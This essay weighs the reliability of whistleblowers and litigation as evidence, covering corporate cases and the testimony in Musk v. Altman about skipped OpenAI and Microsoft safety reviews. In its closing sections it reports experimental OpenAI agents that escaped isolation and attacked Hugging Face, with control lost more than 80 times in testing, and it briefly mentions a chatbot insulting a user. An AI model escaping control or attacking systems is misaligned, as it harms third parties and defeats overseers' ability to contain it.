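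Most whistleblowing reports never reach a regulator. Stubben and Welch's *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports by employees of more than 1,000 listed American companies. The data came from a seller of reporting systems, identified as NAVEX Global in Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*.

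*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), the researchers' CLS Blue Sky Blog post on an earlier draft of the study, reports that companies with heavier use of their internal reporting systems had fewer lawsuits. Use one standard deviation higher was associated with 6.9 per cent fewer significant lawsuits over the next three years and 20.4 per cent less paid in settlements. The researchers think reports let managers fix problems early. But well-run companies may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits for other reasons, and the study can't fully separate the two explanations.

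NAVEX's own annual surveys come closer to measuring how often reports are accurate. In recent years, they have found that the typical company substantiates somewhat over 40 per cent of the reports it investigates. However, the companies are judging complaints about themselves, and many reports concern personnel disputes rather than danger or fraud. An unsubstantiated report may also be true but impossible to prove.

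### Why the SEC's figures are not an accuracy rate

The SEC received about 27,000 whistleblower tips in the financial year that ended in September 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). It awarded more than $60 million to 48 people. The following year it made 65 awards worth more than $158 million, as Smoak (2026) reports in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*.

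The ratio of awards to tips is a poor measure of whistleblowers' honesty because two people can change it so much. Dividing the SEC's 2025 tips by the awards gives one award for about every 560 tips, but two people together sent about 12,000 of those tips. Without their tips, the figure is about one in 310.

A tip can also be accurate and earn nothing, so the SEC's denial of awards to 275 people in 2025 doesn't show that their tips were false. A correct report of a $300,000 fraud doesn't qualify if the penalties stay below the $1 million threshold. Neither does a correct report about pollution or unsafe machinery, unless the company also broke securities law. The SEC can also refuse an award if its staff had already asked the person about the matter or never used the information.

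The SEC also has to choose its cases, because it could not bring tens of thousands a year even if every tip were accurate. In the year to September 2025 it received 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals of all kinds, and closed 1,095 investigations without taking action (Orrick, 2026). The next year it brought 348 actions, 113 of which followed from earlier convictions or court orders (SEC, 2026). The complaint about OpenAI's exit agreements has led to no public action, so it would count as a failure if claims were judged by whether they led to one, although published extracts confirm part of it.

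An award does not prove that everything in a tip was right. One accurate detail may lead investigators to a fraud that the whistleblower misunderstood. To calculate the accuracy rate of tips, someone would have to investigate a random sample thoroughly, including the ones that looked hopeless.

### Jeffrey Wigand and Brown & Williamson

Jeffrey Wigand ran research at the cigarette company Brown & Williamson until it fired him in 1993. In November 1995 he gave a deposition in Mississippi's lawsuit against the tobacco industry. By then, the papers leaked to Stanton Glantz in 1994, most of them from Brown & Williamson, were already public.

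Most of those papers dated from before the mid-1980s, but Wigand could describe what happened after he joined in 1989. He testified that a company lawyer had cut material from the minutes of a scientific meeting about safer cigarettes. He knew what was missing because he had attended the meeting, and no one could have learned it from the edited minutes. He also said the company used ammonia compounds to strengthen the effect of nicotine.

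Brown & Williamson denied his account and sued him for breaking his confidentiality agreement. People working for the company compiled a 500-page file that portrayed him as a habitual liar. When the Wall Street Journal checked the file's main accusations, it found scant or contradictory evidence for many of them.

Wigand testified again in the federal government's case against the industry. In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that Brown & Williamson and other companies had deceived the public about smoking, controlled nicotine to keep people addicted, and used lawyers to suppress research. An appeals court upheld most of her decision.

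Other parts of his account are less certain. Wigand said that Thomas Sandefur, the company's chief executive, lied to Congress in 1994 when he testified that he believed nicotine was not addictive. Sandefur died in 1996, and the Justice Department ended its criminal investigation of the industry without charging any executive with perjury. A Dutch experiment published in 2011 found that smokers absorbed about as much nicotine from a brand with little ammonia as from one with a lot, so Wigand may have been wrong about ammonia's effect on smokers even if he was right about why the company used it.

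### Frances Haugen and Facebook's research

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents before she left in May 2021. The Wall Street Journal began publishing articles based on them that September. The best-known document was a 2019 slide about Instagram, which Facebook owns. It read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls."

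She made the documents easier to understand, though they would have been damaging even without her testimony. She told a Senate hearing how Facebook decided which posts to show people and why employees' proposals for making the site safer often failed, and she suggested what else Congress should request. She was less useful on child safety, the subject that got the most attention. Facebook pointed out that she had not worked on child safety or on Instagram, and had never attended a meeting where top executives made a decision.

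The company, now called Meta, also objected to how people read the slide. It correctly said that the figure referred only to girls who already felt bad about their bodies, not to all teenage girls. Some of the research had involved only about 40 teenagers, and on most of the other problems in the survey, such as loneliness, more of the girls who were struggling said Instagram helped than said it hurt. But Meta's own researchers had written the misleading headline, and their finding about girls who were already unhappy with their bodies was still worrying.

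These surveys recorded what teenagers believed Instagram did to them, which is weak evidence of its actual effects. Litigation later brought out better evidence. More than 40 states sued Meta in 2023, and school districts and families had also sued. In November 2025, a court filing by some of the plaintiffs described a 2020 experiment in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The plaintiffs accuse Meta of burying the result, while Meta says it stopped the project because the method was flawed.

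In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled consumers about how safe its platforms were for young people. The verdict supports Haugen's broader accusation that the company's public statements didn't match what it knew, although much of the case concerned sexual exploitation rather than body image.

### The false accusation at Renault

In August 2010, an anonymous letter to managers at the French carmaker Renault accused a senior executive of taking a bribe. Renault's security department investigated and reported that three managers had secret bank accounts in Switzerland and Liechtenstein, apparently to receive payment for information about electric cars. Renault dismissed all three in January 2011. Its chief executive, Carlos Ghosn, said on television that the company was certain.

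Renault had not seen any bank records. French investigators, who could ask the Swiss and Liechtenstein authorities for help, found that the managers did not have the accounts. The company apologised in March. By then the authorities were investigating one of Renault's own security managers for fraud, because he had obtained money from the company for an informant he would not name.

Specific allegations are usually more believable than vague ones. At Renault, however, the details about banks made a false story more convincing, because nobody at the company could check them and the supposed informant was anonymous. Specific details are a good reason to believe an allegation only when the person making it expects someone to check them.

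### How far the record applies to AI

Fraud investigators can compare what a company did with accounting rules and securities law, and fraud is often exposed when the company runs out of money. Wigand's critics eventually had to contend with millions of pages of tobacco industry documents and decades of research on smokers. Comparable evidence may never settle a claim that an AI model is too dangerous to release. There is no agreed level of acceptable risk, and if the company withholds the model, nobody finds out whether releasing it would have caused a disaster. Even if the company releases it and nothing terrible happens, an insider who put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent could still have been right.

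Even a reliable accuracy rate for fraud whistleblowers would therefore be a poor guide to such a claim, because an accountant's success in recognising false invoices doesn't make an engineer's forecast about AI more likely to be true.

The record from other industries is much more relevant when an insider alleges that a company skipped a safety procedure. Such a claim resembles an ordinary fraud report, because there is a rule to check the company's conduct against and probably documentation of what it did. The safety framework that a large developer must publish under SB 53 can supply the rule, and test logs, approvals and release dates can show whether the company followed it. People may still argue over whether, for example, a shorter test met a vaguely worded commitment, but accountants and lawyers have similar arguments about financial rules.

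Claims about test results are harder to judge. Suppose an employee leaks an internal evaluation in which a model helped someone plan a biological attack. Like Haugen's slides, the document would show what the company knew. How strong it is as evidence of the model's abilities would depend on how well the evaluators designed the test, how many times they ran it, and whether the model gave more help than a textbook. Another team could repeat the test if the company still has that version of the model and lets them use it.

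The evidence on rewards is less relevant, because rewards are paid out of penalties, and a danger that breaks no law leads to no penalty. Stubben and Welch's findings may be more useful, at least as a warning about how to interpret the number of internal reports at an AI company. A company with 50 reports a year may have worse safety problems than a company with none, or its employees may just be more confident that somebody will read their reports.

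## What litigation brought out about OpenAI's safety decisions

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk v. Altman, produced sworn evidence about how the company made safety decisions, although nobody in the case claimed that an AI model had hurt them. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015, sued over what it had done with his donations. Insiders and reporters had already described some of the same events, so their results can be compared with the lawyers'.

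### How a case about donations reached safety

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). He argued that the money was for a non-profit that would develop AI for everyone's benefit, and that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had turned OpenAI into a business to enrich themselves. The donation let Musk claim a financial injury, whereas someone who only feared OpenAI's models would have had no injury to sue over.

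Safety was part of OpenAI's stated mission, so Musk's lawyers could demand documents about it and treat a skipped safety review as evidence that the company had abandoned the purpose he had funded.

Musk filed the case in federal court in August 2024, after withdrawing an earlier one from state court. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company while the case continued. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports that she thought it "a toss-up" whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, a legal duty to use donated property for its stated purpose. But she saw enough public interest in the question to offer an early trial on it. She expected the whole case to take until 2027 or 2028.

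During 2025 the lawyers deposed most of the people who had run OpenAI, including Altman, Brockman, the former technology chief Mira Murati, the co-founder Ilya Sutskever, and two former board members, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. They also deposed Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, which was OpenAI's largest investor and a defendant in the case. OpenAI asked the judge to decide the case without a trial, but she refused in January 2026, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Microsoft fail to scuttle Musk's US claims over for-profit conversion* (2026). Around the same time, the court unsealed thousands of pages of evidence.

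Some of this evidence came from private notes that Brockman kept to himself, so no whistleblower could have leaked them. In the notes, from 2017, he worried about assuring Musk that OpenAI would stay a non-profit. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* quotes him as writing, "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A b-corp is a for-profit company with social aims.)

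Musk's complaint of November 2024 contained 26 claims, but he dropped his fraud claims just before the trial, as Fortune (2026) reported. The two remaining claims against OpenAI and its leaders were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, which means unfairly keeping a benefit. Microsoft also faced a claim that it had helped OpenAI commit the alleged breach. Musk wanted $150 billion in damages for OpenAI's charitable arm, and the removal of Altman and Brockman from their posts.

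### What the verdict left undecided

The trial began in Oakland at the end of April 2026. On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, missing a three-year time limit, according to Fortune (2026). The claim against Microsoft failed because it depended on one of the late claims. Field (2026) explains that the jury was only advisory, so its verdict did not bind the judge. The judge, Gonzalez Rogers, accepted the verdict and dismissed the case. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

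The jurors could reach this verdict by deciding only when the time limit had started to run. They did not have to decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, whether anyone had skipped a safety review, or whether Altman had misled his colleagues about one. The verdict therefore does not establish that OpenAI's safety procedures were adequate or that the testimony was true.

A verdict for Musk might not have settled much about safety. The jurors could have disbelieved all the evidence about safety reviews and still found that OpenAI breached a charitable trust because of how it divided its profits.

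### The GPT-4 test in India

The Deployment Safety Board is the joint OpenAI and Microsoft body meant to review certain models before release. In a description of its safety policies, Microsoft says the two companies set up the board's processes in 2021 and agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review.

In November 2022, a user in India complained on a Microsoft support forum about a chatbot called Sydney, which had told him "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) found the post three months later, after Microsoft had released a new version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot that behaved similarly. Fortune could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a precursor of the new Bing. Microsoft told Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India since late 2020.

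An outsider could therefore have known by early 2023 that Microsoft had tested a strange chatbot on Indian users, but not whether the chatbot used OpenAI's newest model or whether anyone had checked the model first.

Daniel Kokotajlo addressed both questions in June 2024, when he helped publish the "right to warn" letter. He told the New York Times reporter Kevin Roose that some OpenAI employees believed the 2022 tests had used GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Roose (2024) also reported that Kokotajlo "said he was told" that Microsoft had not obtained the safety board's approval. According to Kokotajlo, the board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was acting strangely and did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely.

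The allegation was specific, but he had it second-hand and offered no document. Microsoft's spokesperson, Frank Shaw, denied it, saying the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had approved it.

The denial made the whistleblowers look weak. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, published the same day, pointed out that Microsoft disputed Kokotajlo's "sole specific complaint" in the article. It suggested that confidentiality agreements might explain why the group's charges seemed so thin. This was a fair reading at the time, since Microsoft had the records and Kokotajlo did not. The NZ Herald's copy of the article still carries the denial without a correction.

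Microsoft then reversed itself. Shaw told the New York Times that, after "more research", the company had found that Bing ran "a small flight", a limited test on real users, which included results from an early version of GPT-4. The safety board had not reviewed the test beforehand, though Shaw said the board approved it later. He had confirmed the two main parts of Kokotajlo's claim, but he did not explain in his statement what the board did when it first heard about the problem.

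Kokotajlo's account was accurate, but the public knows this only because Microsoft corrected its initial denial. Nobody had put Shaw under oath or demanded the test records. If Microsoft had stopped looking after that denial, Kokotajlo's most specific allegation would probably still seem like office rumour.

In August 2024, the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2024) asked OpenAI for "a detailed accounting" of every time its products had bypassed safety protocols, and asked what level of capability triggered a review by the safety board. No such accounting appears to have become public.

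### What Campbell and McCauley added

Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for very capable AI until late 2024, testified for Musk on 7 May 2026. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that she told the jury Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the safety board had evaluated it. She did not think the model was very dangerous, but she said OpenAI needed to "set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful" so that people could rely on it to follow its safety processes.

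Her remark about the danger is credible partly because it did not help the side that had called her. It also addresses how much harm the unreviewed model might have done, which neither Kokotajlo nor Microsoft had said in the 2024 reporting.

The jury then watched parts of McCauley's recorded deposition. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she said the board had "buckets of concerns" about Altman, including lies and resistance to oversight. She also described a "toxic culture" in which other people at OpenAI copied his dishonesty. She said, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us."

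McCauley's testimony, as described in that report, helps explain why a missed review would worry a director, though it does not mention India. The board depended on executives to tell it when something had gone wrong. In *OpenAI #12*, Mowshowitz summarises a 2025 account by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, in which Altman did not tell the directors that the Indian test had gone ahead without approval.

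Campbell testified 23 months after Kokotajlo spoke to Roose and about three and a half years after the complaint from India. Microsoft had admitted the central fact long before then. The trial added sworn testimony from a second named insider, including her judgement of how serious the incident was. The press reports do not make clear whether she had seen the review records or had heard about the incident from colleagues. The same uncertainty was the main weakness of Kokotajlo's account.

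Neither whistleblowing nor litigation has publicly established who started the test without a review, or what the safety board wrote when it found out. It is also unclear which body should have reviewed the model. Shaw referred to a "predecessor" of the board in early 2023, while Microsoft's policy document dates the board's processes to 2021. The board may simply have changed its name or membership, but outsiders would still need to see the rules that applied in autumn 2022 to judge how serious the breach was.

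Discovery would have mattered much more if Microsoft had stood by its denial. Because Musk had sued Microsoft too, his lawyers could have demanded the test records and questioned the people who ran the test.

### What Altman told Murati about the lawyers

Murati left OpenAI in 2024 and founded a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab. In a deposition played in court on 6 May 2026, she said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. Asked whether, as she understood it, Altman was telling the truth, she answered "No" (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*).

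She said she found out by asking Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its chief lawyer, after talking to Altman. Kwon's account did not match Altman's. As a precaution, she then had the board review the model.

The outline of this story had been public for more than a year in Hagey's account. Windows Central's summary at the time described a screenshot, apparently from Murati's Slack account, in which Altman indicated that the legal team did not think GPT-4 Turbo needed a review by the joint board. OpenAI's top lawyer denied having said so.

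The account similarly alleged that Altman had told directors the safety board had approved three improvements to GPT-4, but Toner found that it had approved only one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* also reports this allegation. It is easier to check than a general complaint about honesty, because someone could compare Altman's statement with the safety board's list of approvals.

The screenshot had reached the directors through Sutskever, who wrote a 52-page memo about Altman in 2023. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he says that one or more of the three independent directors had asked him to collect "supporting screenshots", so he was assembling a case against Altman. The screenshots are better evidence than his memo because they date from before anyone had decided to dismiss Altman.

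The claim about the lawyers appears in the memo, Hagey's account and the deposition, but all three probably depend largely on Murati. The deposition is her own testimony. Mowshowitz says her Slack screenshots supplied most of the memo's support, and he presumes she was also a key source for Hagey. Kwon's memory of the conversation is the best independent check. If it matches Murati's, the case that Altman's statement was false is strong.

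Altman testified on 12 May and disagreed with the witnesses who had portrayed him as dishonest, according to Ortutay and O'Brien's *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (2026). When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked whether he always told the truth, Altman replied, "I'm sure there are some times in ..." according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). These answers were general, and none of the main press reports of his testimony includes a specific reply to what Murati had said about the legal department.

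There could be an innocent explanation. Altman may have misunderstood a lawyer, spoken to a different one, or assumed that an improved version of an approved model did not need another review. Mowshowitz, who is very critical of Altman, thought leaving this model out of the review process was "not crazy" in itself. Murati's "no" is evidence that the statement was false, but showing that Altman lied would also require proof that he knew it was false. The obvious evidence would be his messages with the legal team that week.

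The public accounts also conflict about whether the review took place. Murati testified that she sent the model to the board. But Molo asked David Schizer, an expert on non-profit organisations, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. If Murati was talking about the same model, as Hagey's account suggests, Molo's assumption was wrong.

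A lawyer's assumption is not evidence, and Schizer did not claim to know what had happened. But someone who read only a short report of his testimony could easily have concluded that the court had heard proof of an unreviewed release. The safety board's minutes would presumably show whether the release was reviewed.

### What the witnesses conceded

OpenAI's lawyers got Campbell to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's AI company, xAI. This was damaging to Musk, who had presented himself to the jury as a leading advocate of AI safety. But it did not contradict what she had said about India, since OpenAI could be more careful than xAI and still have let a partner skip a review.

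The lawyers also suggested to Campbell that OpenAI could not pursue its mission without enormous computing power, which it obtained through deals with Microsoft. She accepted that commercial products needed this computing power, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". The questions limited what the jury could infer from her evidence but did not undermine the facts she had described.

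Murati said that her criticism of Altman was "completely management related", and that she had wanted him to lead clearly and stop undermining her. She did not claim that he had tried to release a dangerous model. Her testimony about the legal department is therefore better evidence of how much colleagues could rely on Altman's statements about safety procedures than of any danger to the public.

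A list of complaints dated 30 September 2022, which Mira Murati apparently gave to Sam Altman directly, supports her description of her motives. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) quotes the list, in which she wrote of "constant panic" and priorities that kept changing. She wrote it more than a year before the board dismissed Altman, so she was not inventing a justification afterwards.

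Other exhibits were awkward for Murati, whose concerns had helped persuade the directors to dismiss Altman in November 2023. She then exchanged 78 text messages with him in 14 hours about whether he could return, and was the first to sign the employees' letter demanding his reinstatement. Toner testified that Murati had waited to see which side would win, without realising that her own support could decide it.

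Murati may still be right about what Altman told her. She could have believed both that he had misled her and that dismissing him would destroy the company. She testified that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). But the texts gave the jury reason to ask how seriously she took his conduct at the time. A litigant can demand such messages, which a source talking to a journalist could leave out.

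The jury also learned about the interests of witnesses who criticised Altman. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI board member, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" that the company released ChatGPT without telling it. Zilis works for Neuralink, one of Musk's companies, and is the mother of four of his children. Her account may well be true, since the Wall Street Journal also reported that Altman didn't tell the board about the launch, but a reader would want to know about those connections before relying on it.

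### The breakthrough report

In November 2023, days after the board dismissed Altman, Reuters reported that OpenAI researchers had warned the directors about a powerful AI discovery. It cited unnamed sources and had not seen the letter said to contain the warning. The story spread widely because it seemed to explain a decision for which the board had given only vague reasons. Warren's office was still relying on the story nine months later, when it wrote that the board had acted partly because of "concerns over commercializing advances before understanding the consequences".

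None of the trial testimony that journalists reported appears to support the story. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" for Altman's dismissal and described a pattern involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight. McCauley gave similar reasons. Sutskever confirmed that his memo accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. According to Mowshowitz, Hagey's account also traced the dismissal to Altman's conduct as a manager.

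Musk's lawyers had good reason to look for the researchers' letter because it would have helped them argue that OpenAI was putting commerce ahead of its mission. They questioned three of the four directors who had voted to remove Altman. If a warning about a breakthrough had been the main reason for the dismissal, at least one of them would probably have said so.

The evidence counts strongly against the idea that a breakthrough led to Altman's dismissal, but only weakly against the claim that somebody wrote to the board. Researchers could have sent a warning letter that had no effect on the vote. The public has also seen only parts of the depositions, and witnesses answer the questions that lawyers choose to ask.

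Toner's testimony also shows that an insider's account doesn't always change much under oath. Fortune (2024) reported that she had said on a podcast that year that Altman always had an "innocuous-sounding" explanation for the board's concerns, and that the four directors had stopped believing him. Her sworn account two years later was much the same. People who believed her in 2024 already understood why she voted as she did, though they had not seen Murati's messages or heard Sutskever's evidence.

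The Reuters story and Kokotajlo's claim about India both began with things people had heard inside OpenAI. Kokotajlo named a product, a country and a missing approval, so Microsoft could check its records for the test. But only the people who wrote or received the letter Reuters described could produce it, and none has done so publicly.

### Why the court record is incomplete

Musk's lawyers were trying to prove that OpenAI had misused a charity, so they needed to know whether Altman had misled people about a safety review. They had much less reason to find out which tests the review included, how often models failed them, or whether the tests could detect a serious danger. A regulator studying OpenAI's safety would have started with those questions.

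Confidentiality also limited what outsiders learned. OpenAI (2025) filed a redacted version of its request for a decision without trial, and the court released only parts of the depositions. Most people relied on journalists' accounts of the testimony, which sometimes conflict. Bloomberg Government reported that Murati had accused Musk of "creating chaos" among executives, while Khaleej Times reported that she had accused Altman. Khaleej Times is almost certainly right, because Musk had left OpenAI's board in 2018.

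Murati's claim is particularly hard to check because the best evidence of what OpenAI's lawyers thought about GPT-4 Turbo would be their own messages, which are probably privileged. In the reported extracts, Murati says that Kwon and Altman gave different accounts, but she does not repeat the advice itself. OpenAI could have voluntarily produced the advice if it supported Altman, though the company may have had other reasons to keep it private, such as avoiding demands for related documents.

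The case was also expensive. Schizer, one expert on one side, charged $1,500 an hour and estimated that he had earned $300,000 to $375,000 from it by the time he testified. Musk is the richest person in the world, and few other donors to a non-profit could have paid for a case of this size, particularly one whose damages would go to the charity.

Even with an early trial date, the case took 21 months from the federal complaint to the verdict. The safety evidence mostly concerned decisions from 2022 and 2023 about models that OpenAI had since replaced several times. Nothing in the main reports of the trial concerned the experimental agents that attacked Hugging Face two months after the trial ended. An employee who had seen those agents escaping could have warned someone the same day.

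Finally, Musk is a competitor. OpenAI suspected from the start that he was using the courts to get at its technology, according to *Sam Altman's OpenAI comes out swinging against 'incoherent' and 'frivolous' Elon Musk* (Hetzner, 2024). A judge can reduce that risk with a protective order that lets only a competitor's outside lawyers see the most sensitive documents, but the order also keeps those documents from the public.

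A competitor has an obvious reason to pick the most embarrassing documents, but OpenAI could also use discovery against Musk. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyers argued Musk had been content with a for-profit OpenAI when he thought he would control it. Altman testified that when his co-founders asked what would happen to that control if Musk died, Musk suggested passing it to his children. The jury therefore heard evidence against both men, whereas readers of a leak normally see only the documents one person selected.

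### What California's lawsuit could compel

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. As a litigant, he can ask a judge to order OpenAI to hand over what it withheld in response to his earlier subpoenas, and to penalise the company if it refuses.

The most useful documents would probably be those from before the attack. The state could ask for the agents' activity logs, the decisions about how to isolate them, and any messages in which employees warned that the isolation might fail. The state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and it could ask for records of those incidents too. These records could show whether managers knew the problem kept happening and what they did about it.

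The state could also depose the engineers who ran the tests and require OpenAI to send a representative who had prepared to testify for the whole company. It could subpoena Hugging Face. It could also subpoena METR, which investigated the attack, and compare METR's published findings with the material METR received.

A deposition would also help insiders who want to speak but have signed confidentiality agreements. A private contract does not excuse a witness from a subpoena, so former employees such as Tomek Korbak might have to describe events they cannot safely discuss in public. OpenAI could still object to questions about legal advice and ask the judge to keep answers about its technology secret. The judge might well agree to some secrecy, because details of how the agents escaped could help someone repeat the attack.

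The claims in the complaint limit what California can demand. Evidence about the Indian test or GPT-4 Turbo has little obvious connection to an attack in 2026. The state could argue that OpenAI had notice from earlier skipped reviews that people were bypassing its safety procedures. OpenAI would reply that those reviews concerned the release of chatbots, not the isolation of experimental agents. OpenAI's argument seems stronger, unless the same people or procedures were responsible for both.

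California might get documents sooner than Musk did. If its case stays in state court, it can normally demand documents ten days after serving the complaint, and a request to dismiss does not automatically stop discovery. But OpenAI can ask the judge to delay discovery or look for grounds to move the case to federal court. Disputes over privilege and trade secrets could also take many months.

The Attorney General does not compete with OpenAI, so the company cannot plausibly accuse him of wanting its technology. But he is an elected politician and may gain from a prominent case even if it fails. He can also agree to a settlement, which could require OpenAI to publish its documents, as Minnesota's did with the tobacco companies, or could leave them unpublished. By early December the case was less than three weeks old, and no documents from its discovery appear to have become public.
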